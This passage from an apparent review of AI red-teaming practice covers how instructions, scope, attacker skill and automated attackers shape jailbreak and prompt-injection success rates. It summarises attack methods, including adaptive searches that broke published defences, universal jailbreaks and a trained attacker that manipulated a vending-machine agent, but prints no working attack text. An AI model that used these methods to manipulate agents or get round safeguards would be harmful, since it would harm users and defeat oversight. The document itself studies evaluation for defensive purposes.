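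The results for examples and definitions are weaker than they appear in the table, because the researchers did not assign either feature at random. Only the Anthropic and UK texts contained examples, and only the Meta and UK texts defined harm, so anything else that distinguishes those texts from the others could have caused the difference. In a second run, with a stronger attacking model, neither effect was statistically significant until the researchers removed the term that accounted for differences between the five texts. They correctly explain that the two features overlap too closely with the texts for the statistics to separate them. For the same reason, the data cannot show that the examples themselves caused the difference. The results for the kind of harm and the level of detail are more reliable, because the researchers did assign those at random.

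The instructions are also a weak predictor of any single attack's outcome. The four features in the table account for about 6 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and adding the target, the kind of harm and the source text raises this to about 10 per cent. The instructions can still change the average considerably, since the rate with examples was 1.5 times the rate without. All the figures depend on one automated judge. Only programs received the instructions, and nobody has run the same experiment on people.

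Instructions also changed the content of the attacks. For the same psychological harm and the same target, the Gray Swan text led to a prompt in which the model was a forum moderator searching for distressed members, while the Anthropic text led to one in which it was a therapist facing a distressed client. Those prompts could expose quite different failures. Some instructions did not produce the intended kind of attack. One set based on Meta's text was meant to threaten users' autonomy, but it produced first drafts in which someone feeling low asked for motivation.

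Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely a design decision, and that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing what instructions the attackers were given. The claim about success rates follows directly from their results. The claim about coverage goes somewhat further than the experiment, which measured how often attackers achieved a harm they had been told to seek and did not count harms that nobody had named.

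### Who sets the scope

In many companies, red teamers have little say in what they look for. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. One outside expert, invited to test a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms. His job was to write prompts and see whether the chatbot repeated any of the terms. At a social media company, four colleagues each watched for their own set of keywords, and their discussions stayed within those keywords. A chatbot that humiliated a user without using a listed word would have passed both tests.

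Starting late also narrows the scope of red teaming. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after the software was built, and four described cases just before public release. Fixing a serious problem at that stage is expensive. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that his team should let the defenders, or "blue team", win. Another worked on weather-prediction software, where the attackers found a way to pause the sensors connected to the AI. The managers at first liked the fake disasters that the attacks produced and considered using them for publicity, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

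Commercial priorities also shape which harms companies test for. An engineer at an online retailer explained that regulators punish the worst offender, so the company aimed to be second worst. Knowing the product well can also mislead testers. Another participant said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for bugs where the training suggests, and become less creative.

These accounts come from a small group in one country. More than half the participants had done red teaming for less than a year, and their managers did not give their side. The interviews show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are.

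Researchers who build public collections of attack prompts have more freedom, but many take their scope from someone else. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse such datasets. Ten had reused existing datasets, and they generally kept the harm categories too. One participant, working from AdvBench, chose mostly requests about illegal activity because they seemed more severe to him than fake news about celebrities. Another participant's team, building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

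All 22 participants in the study had a background in computer science, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from another field. One of them admitted that judging an answer about poison gas requires a professional. Nineteen studied only single prompts, although a model that refuses a blunt request may comply over a longer conversation. Only three participants came from industry, so the study mainly describes academic practice.

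Repeated tests provide weaker evidence when they reuse the same list of harms. If a bank hires two testing firms and both start from AdvBench, they will overlook many of the same harms. If the second firm also finds no problems, its result adds much less evidence than it would if the firm had made its own list.

### What users complain about

Designers can check their predictions against the failures that users report. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *STAR*, though their main aim was to steer attackers towards kinds of harm the attackers might otherwise neglect. A program wrote instructions for each attempt by combining up to five parameters: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the type of use to imitate, a topic of the attacker's choice, and sometimes a demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 attackers followed these instructions in 8,360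 conversations with a proprietary, possibly unreleased model.

The researchers then pooled samples from four sources and had an algorithm sort them into 20 clusters by meaning. The sources were their own exercise (STAR), Anthropic's 2022 attacks, the 2023 DEF CON event, and real conversations in which users of a commercial system had flagged undesired behaviour. Each exercise had a different focus. Conversations from STAR were mostly about gender and racial bias, which the researchers had asked participants to target. Anthropic's attackers most often sought help with malicious acts.

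The conversations that users flagged differed from those in all three red-teaming exercises. Requests for advice and recommendations made up 954 of the 3,165 flagged conversations, but only 20 of 3,767 from Anthropic, 16 of 3,883 from DEF CON and 52 of 3,976 from STAR. Another 426 flagged conversations concerned software or image analysis, compared with 12 from the three exercises combined. Together, these two clusters made up 44 per cent of the flagged conversations and less than 2 per cent of each exercise.

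The 44 per cent figure does not measure how much harm the exercises missed. A user may flag a chatbot because the code it wrote does not run, while a red team looks for rarer and worse outcomes, such as help with a crime. People who seek dangerous help and get it seldom complain. The clustering may also have picked up differences in writing style, and STAR's attackers could not upload documents as real users could. But bad advice is one of the two harms the bank worries about, and the bank would barely test for it if it borrowed its prompts from any of these exercises.

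Because Weidinger and colleagues made combinations of race and gender a parameter, they also found a pattern that a looser design would probably have missed. The model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about any one race or gender taken alone, but it was more likely to do so about some combinations, including certain groups of non-white women. They had no parameter for age or disability and tested only in English, so the exercise could not reveal similar patterns involving age, disability or other languages. Adding parameters makes the instructions harder for attackers to follow, and comparing every combination requires many more conversations.

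### The coverage gap

Researchers have measured omissions most directly in language. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population that designers had in mind and the population that uses the system. Most standard safety benchmarks are in English, and their authors work in a few countries. Gaikwad argues that the harms they miss are concentrated in other languages and in non-Western settings.

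To test for such a gap, Gaikwad machine-translated 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and a filter called Llama-Guard-3-1B labelled each reply as safe or unsafe. Gaikwad set aside 25 copyright requests because they turned out to measure the model's ability. The model could reproduce song lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba.

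The remaining 75 requests produced no unsafe replies in English. In the other five languages, they produced 35 unsafe replies out of 375, or 9.3 per cent, with rates ranging from 6.7 per cent in Tagalog to 10.7 per cent in Swahili and Bengali. By the rule of three, the true failure rate in English could be as high as 4 per cent, which is still lower than the rate found in any other language. If the rates were equal, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be about 1 in 800, according to a statistical test. This slightly overstates the certainty, because the 375 prompts are translations of the same 75 requests.

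The main weakness is that no human speaker checked the translations or the labels. Of the 35 unsafe replies, 24 came from the 25 requests that refer to an accompanying passage, where a translation program has more text to get wrong. Gaikwad compared two translation programs and found that discarding translations on which they disagreed changed the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points. The labels had no such check. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, classes a larger version of the filter that labelled the replies as English-only, and reports that filters of every type scored highest in English. A labeller that is weak in Yoruba could mark safe replies as unsafe or miss unsafe ones. Gaikwad expects the true gap to be larger, because native speakers use slang and local references that translation removes.

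The gap between languages is much smaller in newer and larger models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 prompts and replies. The models gave unsafe replies 24.5 per cent of the time in languages with little training text, including Swahili and Bengali, and 22.2 per cent of the time in a group including English and Chinese. The difference was not statistically significant. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the two groups were within one percentage point of each other. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores both in English and across four languages. Other models' scores varied more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 overall.

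Gaikwad's figures are therefore evidence about one small model and a poor guide to the best current ones. Gaikwad stated in advance that the argument would be weaker if failures were spread evenly across languages, and in these results the failures of the leading developers' models are spread almost evenly.

But a translated list of harms tests only for the harms already on it. If a benchmark omits a form of fraud local to Lagos, its Yoruba translation will omit it too. This limits both the reassuring results and Gaikwad's own probe, whose 75 requests all came from an English benchmark. The probe shows that English tests can miss a known harm in another language, but it doesn't test the larger claim that whole categories of harm are missing.

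Few datasets could answer this question. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that impressive claims about multilingual coverage often did not hold for individual languages. A developer may truthfully report testing in dozens of languages even though its Hausa tests are far worse than its English ones.

Gaikwad supports the larger claim with historical examples. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment, and human procedures. Other researchers later recovered secret keys by timing a computation or measuring the current it drew. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration excluded women who could become pregnant from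 most early drug trials between 1977 and 1993, so the data on doses and side effects came mainly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices read dangerously low oxygen as normal nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Each test was sound for what it covered. Gaikwad adds that people from outside the original community made the correction every time, but this is less certain. The papers on timing and on hardware faults appeared at leading cryptography conferences, so the people who wrote them were hardly outsiders. The precedents are convincing evidence that a respected test can leave out a large group of people for decades, but weaker evidence about who is likely to notice.

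### Ways to look beyond the list

Designers can try to avoid limiting the attackers by giving them no list of topics. In 2022, Anthropic asked people to make the AI behave badly and encouraged them to invent their own topics. Weidinger and colleagues found that the resulting conversations clustered around crime, malicious requests and sexual stories, and concluded that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones. People without a list tend to try what they already know or what looks easy. The researchers cite DEF CON as a second example, but its contestants worked from set challenges, and the clusters largely match those challenges. The evidence against open-ended instructions therefore comes mainly from Anthropic's dataset, which the researchers compared with their own after the fact.

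Designers can also base their categories on what people do. One participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues collected forum posts in which users described manipulating a chatbot, then sorted them into six types of risk. CSET proposes giving an early version to a small group of users and using their behaviour to decide what the red team should test. At the bank, a hundred customers might reveal within a week that some of them write in Polish, but they would be less likely to reveal what a patient fraudster would do.

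For a narrow product, CSET suggests specifying what a model may do instead of listing what it must not do. The bank could allow its chatbot to answer questions about loans and fees, report the logged-in customer's balance, and do nothing else. Attackers would then count any other behaviour as a failure, including harms that nobody had imagined. This would not catch poor answers within the permitted tasks, such as worse loan advice in Polish, and it is of little use for a general assistant that people expect to help with almost anything.

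Outside designers may think of harms that insiders overlook. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how government bodies from nine jurisdictions, including Kenya, Japan and France, jointly tested models in ten languages. One of their aims was a common approach to testing. A common approach makes results easier to compare, but everyone who adopts it can miss the same harms its designers overlooked.

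Outsiders must have a say in the scope. The expert who tested the Chinese government's chatbot came from outside, but he arrived after others had written the keyword list. STAR tested more carefully what outsiders contribute. Members of the targeted demographic group carried out half of the attacks on that group, and they succeeded no more often than other attackers. Group membership mattered in judging, where members marked 50 per cent of the hate-speech conversations as breaking the rule, against 41 per cent for non-members. Gaikwad cites STAR as evidence that people catch the failures their background prepares them to expect, but its results support this only for judging. STAR did not test whether this also holds for design, because its instructions fixed which rule to break and whom to target, so participants had no chance to propose a new kind of harm.

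Outside experts also cannot replace users. A participant in the study by Ren and colleagues worked on a therapy chatbot whose developers had consulted psychologists. The psychologists recommended standard questionnaires that worked well in a clinic, but many users were confused or annoyed to receive them from a chatbot.

Gaikwad recommends that every benchmark list the languages, countries and settings it leaves out. Evaluators should also measure how quickly they discover new categories of harm separately from how thoroughly they search known ones. Programs are good at searching known categories thoroughly, but people still write their instructions. The time and computing power required are a poor excuse for ignoring other languages, since Gaikwad's whole probe ran on a laptop in about two hours.

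The most serious objection to this concern about design is that developers can fix what they missed. Users encounter a harm, someone reports it, and the developer adds it to the next round of tests and training. Language is a fairly good example. Gaikwad cites a 2023 study in which researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards in 79 per cent of attempts by translating requests into less common languages. The newer models in *ROK-FORTRESS* show almost no such weakness, which suggests that developers can close a gap once researchers have publicised it.

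A harm can be repaired only after someone notices it and tells a person who can act on it. Developers and researchers learn of many failures from public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on English-language news. If a bank's chatbot misleads Polish customers about an overdraft fee, they may blame themselves or complain to a branch where nobody connects the complaint with the chatbot. Faster updates would not help these customers if the developers never heard about the problem. Even a published warning may achieve little. Researchers had documented by 2005 that pulse oximeters were less accurate on dark skin, yet a study fifteen years later found that the devices were still more likely to miss low oxygen levels in Black patients.

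## How results depend on the attackers' skill, effort and tools

Suppose the bank's designers have settled the harms, the instructions, the copy of the chatbot and the judge, and their five specialists extract three balances in two weeks. Five other specialists with the same instructions might extract thirty, or none. Feffer and colleagues reworded the instructions in their experiment but kept the attacker the same. They also sorted past exercises by the attackers' expertise, their number and how long they worked. The number of attackers ranged from fewer than a hundred to more than a thousand.

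### What 324 crowdworkers found

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* describes an early exercise in which attackers varied widely in output and skill. In 2022 Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The researchers gave everyone the same open-ended instructions and assigned them to models at random. About 50 people produced roughly 80 per cent of the 38,961 attacks. The researchers also estimated each person's skill at drawing out harmful replies, and found that some were particularly effective while others were not.

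How Anthropic paid people probably explains some of this. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who worked faster earned more. Some wrote a single request for an insult and then changed a word or two each time. Such attacks make the dataset bigger but test little that is new.

The 38,961 attacks collected from crowdworkers left large gaps. Anthropic's staff, attacking the models informally, found successful types of attack that do not appear in the crowdworkers' data. The models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attempts to make them produce harmful code. They thought that more experts among the attackers might have led to such attempts.

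The unevenness among workers mattered less for comparing models. One of the study's main results was that, among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack. This still held after the researchers accounted for the most prolific workers and for differences in skill. A different group of workers would probably have reported a different success rate, but might well have ranked the models in the same order.

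### Stronger attackers, same targets

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in an email, web page or file to make an AI agent that reads it act against its user's wishes. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their inventors' own tests. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack method to suit each defence, gave it plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

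Some of their results come from a benchmark in which an agent handles email, travel bookings and similar work. In the table below, the fixed attack is one standard message, and the search is an automated attacker that revises its attacks as the target responds, using up to 800 queries. Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, PIGuard is a filter, and MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions.

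| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The search contradicts two conclusions that a tester with only the fixed message would draw: that GPT-5 Mini needs no defence, and that either PIGuard or MELON solves the problem for Gemini. Many of the defences' inventors had relied on fixed collections of old attacks or on general-purpose attack programs that they had not adapted to the defence.

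Results also depend on what the attacker knows about the target. With a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time, while one that used full knowledge of how MELON works succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers some advantages that a criminal might not have, such as access to a filter's confidence score when attacking it with a search program. They assumed a well-informed attacker with a large budget because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, not how hard it would be. Their figures therefore refute the claim that these defences are robust, but don't predict how often the bank's fraudster would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

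### People against a program

The same researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. In 29 scenarios, the competitors and the search program attacked the same combination of model and defence. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent of them. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the program.

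People as a group beat the program, but the program beat two of the three individuals it could be compared with. Neither comparison is entirely fair. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the program ran only once on each. Its results varied so much between runs that several attempts might have raised its score considerably. The people also spread their effort unevenly across the scenarios.

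The average competitor is an even worse guide to what people can do. Nasr and colleagues point out that open contests attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly. In one pair of challenges, competitors attacked six models with and without a filter called PromptGuard. For five of the six models, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 per cent succeeded with the filter and 9.3 per cent without it. The likely explanation is that the two challenges drew different people, or people with different amounts of practice, since a filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool.

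Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how few participants in a large contest may succeed. The company has run 19 public competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. One set of its figures covers 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8 per cent of attempts, but only 1,179 people, about 26 per cent, ever succeeded. A team of five people picked at random from this group would have a 22 per cent chance of including no one who had broken a model. Some of the unsuccessful participants may have sent only a few messages before leaving, so their failure may reflect a lack of effort as well as a lack of skill.

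### A private trial and a public one

Anthropic got different results from two groups of attackers when it tested filters meant to stop its model Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The company's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private exercise in 2024 in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for a universal jailbreak, but none of them found one. In this case, a universal jailbreak meant a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions.

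In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version. Within about a week, four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

The target and the questions had changed as well as the attackers. The version in the private exercise also refused many harmless requests, which made it impractical to release, and the newer version refused far fewer. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the target. Still, anyone who had read only the private result, with its thousands of hours, could easily have expected the public to fail too.

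### Hours, queries and money

If every model eventually breaks, knowing that an expert broke one doesn't help much in judging which is safer. In Kaur's terms, such a test has no discrimination. Evaluators can still compare models by how much effort each took to break.

The simplest measure of attackers' effort is the number of hours they need to break a model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute's attackers broke every leading model they tried, but that the time they needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. A record of only success or failure would have missed this progress. The time also depended on the type of harm, with about 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, since capability scores accounted for only about 10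 per cent of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the improvement to developers' engineering work on safeguards.

These times come from specialists who attack models for a living. The bank's fraudster, with his few free evenings, might need far longer than 7 hours to find a jailbreak himself, or only a few minutes if he finds somebody else's on a forum. The time needed to discover a jailbreak is therefore separate from the time needed to reuse one, though borrowed jailbreaks often stop working because developers tend to block the exact wording of attacks that circulate widely.

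Testers can also count queries. An attack that works once in a hundred independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of working at least once in 200. An attacker who learns from each reply will do better, but the calculation will overstate how many goals he achieves if some are impossible regardless of the number of attempts.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows why the number of attempts matters. Reflection AI hired Gray Swan to attack Beam, an open-weight model, with an automated attacker called Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. For cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, single attempts rarely succeeded, but repeated attempts succeeded in most scenarios. For biological and chemical weapons, repeated attempts succeeded in fewer than half.

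Attackers who use very different methods can be compared in terms of money. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, tested leading models from four companies in July 2026. According to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), it collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. An experienced red-teamer then built another 500 attacks from the same blocks.

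| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

About one in 16 random attacks worked on Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks worked 77 per cent of the time on Grok 4.5 and 46 per cent of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 12 and 26 times the random rates, respectively. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several areas at once. Changing the attacker made a very large difference to the results for the two weaker models but none for the two stronger ones.

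Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five areas, the expert's success rates closely tracked those of the random attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the expert had little chance to find a new kind of weakness, because the study required the expert to use the same 67 blocks and spread the 500 attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies.

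The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Someone who first had to build it would pay more, and a skilled attacker could pay less by testing better candidates. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the costs as a measure of difficulty rather than a market price, and adds that the results for the two stronger models do not certify that they are safe.

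The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because the testers found no universal jailbreak whose cost they could calculate. By the rule of three, fewer than about one in 333 of these random attacks would work on either of the stronger models. The limit applies only to attacks of this type. FAR.AI left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target's replies, because they were too expensive to run on this scale. Nasr and colleagues used such methods to break defences that had resisted fixed attacks.

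### What 1,500 hours can mean

Reflection AI also hired two contractors, Handshake and Mercor, which supplied 1,000 and 500 hours of human red teaming on Beam. That is a lot of work, but the total would be the same whether ten experts worked for 150 hours each or 1,500 beginners worked for one hour each. The report's account of this work does not include the number of testers, their experience, or how many failures they found.

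The hours also covered 13 categories of harm, from biological weapons to copyright, or about 115 hours each if split evenly. The testers worked on several versions of the model during its development, and Reflection AI used the failures they found to train later versions. Testing an early version provides only weak evidence about the final one, and the report does not break down the total hours by version.

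Reflection AI's shorter internal exercise is also hard to interpret, because its staff made more than 2,000 attempts "over 96 hours", which could mean four days or 96 person-hours of work. If it means person-hours, they spent an average of less than three minutes on each attempt, which is too little time for an expert who needs 7 hours to find a jailbreak.

A reference model with known weaknesses would help here too. If Handshake's testers had broken one in 20 minutes and then failed to break Beam in 100 hours, their failure would be good evidence that Beam is hard to break.

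### A program trained to attack

A bank that doubts its choice of specialists could use a program to attack its chatbots instead. Anyone with the same program can repeat the exercise, and the program can attack a second chatbot as thoroughly as the first. The bank can also make far more attempts than it could pay people to make.

OpenAI has built the most ambitious such program so far. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, chiefly with prompt injections. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its main models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well.

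The training method is called self-play because the attacker and the models it attacks (the defenders) learn at the same time. Each round begins with an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or writing code. The training system chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant something, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as stealing private data. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender and sees what happens before submitting a final version. If the attack breaks the rules, automatic checks reject it and the attacker scores nothing. Otherwise, the defender carries out its task with the attack in place. The attacker scores if it reaches its goal, and the defender scores if it ignores the attack and finishes the task. Both models learn from their scores, so each faces a stronger opponent as training goes on.

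In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks that worked on that defender. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths. In one trial with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

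Researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human competitors did on average when it wrote a single attack without practising on the target. It did much better when it could practise first, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-5.5's gain from practice came entirely from a tool, since the attacking model was the same in both cases.

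GPT-Red's lead over people is only over the average competitor. In Nasr's competition, the average competitor performed far below the best one, and even further below everyone combined. Wallace and colleagues accept that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, writing in a footnote that people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red".

GPT-Red's advantage was also greatest on hard problems. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red at first but then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. A bank that ran only the easier tasks would see little difference between the two programs.

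Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and talking to customers. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on, and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three. This is better evidence than a benchmark, because the final attack had to work on a system in daily use. But the researchers had chosen the target and the goals, and few real attackers would start with such a good simulation.

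### Whether automation removes the dependence on people

Automated attackers differ in skill too. Against the same undefended models, the search program used by Nasr and colleagues always succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro but failed a quarter of the time against GPT-5 Mini. Training can also make an attacker more effective against some targets than others. For its prompt-injection tests, Gray Swan used a version of Shade trained against Claude models, so Reflection AI warns readers to be careful when comparing different models' results. An attacker trained against Claude could make another developer's model look safer than it is.

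Something similar affects OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6, which it trained on attacks from GPT-Red. In the scenarios from the 2025 competition, GPT-Red now succeeds against that model less than 4 per cent of the time. This is a real improvement, and Wallace and colleagues kept some kinds of task and attack out of the training to test whether the model had learned more than the examples. But an attacker is likely to do badly against a model trained on its attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, but those attacks were aimed at earlier models. New attackers who could adapt to GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

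A company that can afford a training run on this scale can test its own models with a strong attacker that outsiders cannot easily build. If the bank's testers use a weaker program on the same model, they may find no failures where OpenAI would find some.

### Searching a list and adding to it

GPT-Red searches very efficiently for ways to cause the harms that its designers have named. Success at this task means finding more failures per hour or per dollar. Noticing a harm or an attacker that nobody has considered is a different task, and success at it adds to the list of harms or changes the threat model.

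The chatbot's trouble with Polish illustrates the difference. Suppose the bank sets up a program to extract other customers' balances. The program may well try writing in Polish, since the automated search by Nasr and colleagues tried several languages without being told to. If Polish helps, the program will learn to use it. But if the chatbot gives Polish customers worse advice about loans, the program won't learn to report this, because the bank rewards it only for extracting balances.

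GPT-Red's training rewards only attacks that follow rules set by Wallace and colleagues. They chose the kinds of goal and let the attacker change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files. They had good reason, since an attacker without these rules could win by altering parts of the system that no outsider can reach. But if the rules forbid changes that an outsider could make, GPT-Red will learn to avoid attacks that would reveal the mistake.

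People sometimes find harms that are not on the list. Ahmad and colleagues report that when OpenAI tested the spoken version of GPT-4o, red-teamers found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Because this behaviour was unintended, a program rewarded for getting forbidden answers might have ignored it. Ahmad and colleagues also report that after a company's staff choose which areas to test, outside experts often broaden the selection.

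There is also a case for automation. GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to its makers, although other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had reviewed the attacks from their own search program and noticed no completely new strategy. This is progress, but the new attack is another way to steal data, which was already on the list of harms.

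Programs have begun to help people decide what to test. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, people defined narrow topics, such as a type of malware, and wrote the first example requests. A language model then wrote 15 candidate requests for each topic, and experts reviewed the ones that the researchers selected. OpenAI turns its models' ordinary training tasks into exercises for GPT-Red, so it can also test each new kind of task for prompt injection. A bank could ask a language model what might go wrong with its chatbot, and the model might well suggest poor service in other languages, which the bank's designers forgot.

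Deciding which suggestions matter would be harder for the program. A language model can list hundreds of possible harms in a minute, but somebody who knows the bank's customers still has to choose the ones worth testing. To reward an attacker for finding new harms during training, designers would also need an automatic judge that could recognise a harm nobody had described to it.

People are not especially good at adding to the list of harms either. Anthropic's crowdworkers had almost complete freedom, but they mostly chose familiar topics and overlooked code. The comparisons by Nasr and Wallace do not show whether people or programs are better at finding new harms, because both were given the same goals and scored on how often they reached them. A fairer test would give experts and a program the same description of a product, with no list of harms, and ask each for failures. A year later,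 the researchers could check which of those failures customers had met.

Until someone runs such a test, there is a good argument for using both people and programs. Ahmad and colleagues describe exercises in which people write a first set of attacks and a program generates many similar ones. At the bank, a Polish-speaking employee might notice one bad answer about an overdraft, and the program could then try four thousand variations of the question overnight.

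## How success is judged and counted

Red teaming results depend on subjective judgements made after an exercise, as well as on designers' choices before it. A person or program decides whether each attack worked and how bad the result was, and someone chooses how to count it. For example, if a bank's chatbot gives four thousand replies about overdrafts, somebody has to decide which of them count as bad advice. Two teams could therefore report different attack success rates for exactly the same replies.

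Attackers and judges often disagree. At DEF CON in 2023, the graders accepted fewer than half of the conversations that contestants submitted as successes.

### Agreed and contested harms

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, distinguish "consentive" risks, such as leaked private data, where people agree on what the risk is and how dangerous it is, from "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, where they do not. The bank's exercise covers one of each, since its staff will agree about a leaked balance but not always about misleading advice.

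Most research concerns contested harms. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and his co-authors surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. They conclude that researchers have put too much effort into outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts. That doesn't quite follow, because people who disagree about what counts as hate speech may still agree about the worst examples. Their classification is also debatable. Feffer and his co-authors treat bomb-making instructions as dissentive and insecure computer code as consentive, though a teacher might well ask for insecure code to show students what to avoid. They accept that real risks lie on a spectrum between the two categories.

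### How much raters disagree

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One prompt that divided them asked which objects academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that could come from a researcher or from a person in danger.

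Some of the disagreement depended on who was rating. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But these and other personal traits explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings, whereas the content of the prompts explained 27 per cent. Replacing the raters would therefore usually shift the scores less than replacing the prompts.

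Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), people rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images from 0 to 4. When asked how harmful they found an image themselves, Black raters gave an average of 1.2 and white raters 0.77. When asked how harmful other people would find it, Black raters gave an average of 1.35 and white raters 1.15, a gap less than half as large.

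Experts can disagree when they judge a model's replies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists shared a scoring guide, but their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews showed that they were applying different but coherent clinical approaches, which prioritized immediate safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that none of them had proposed.

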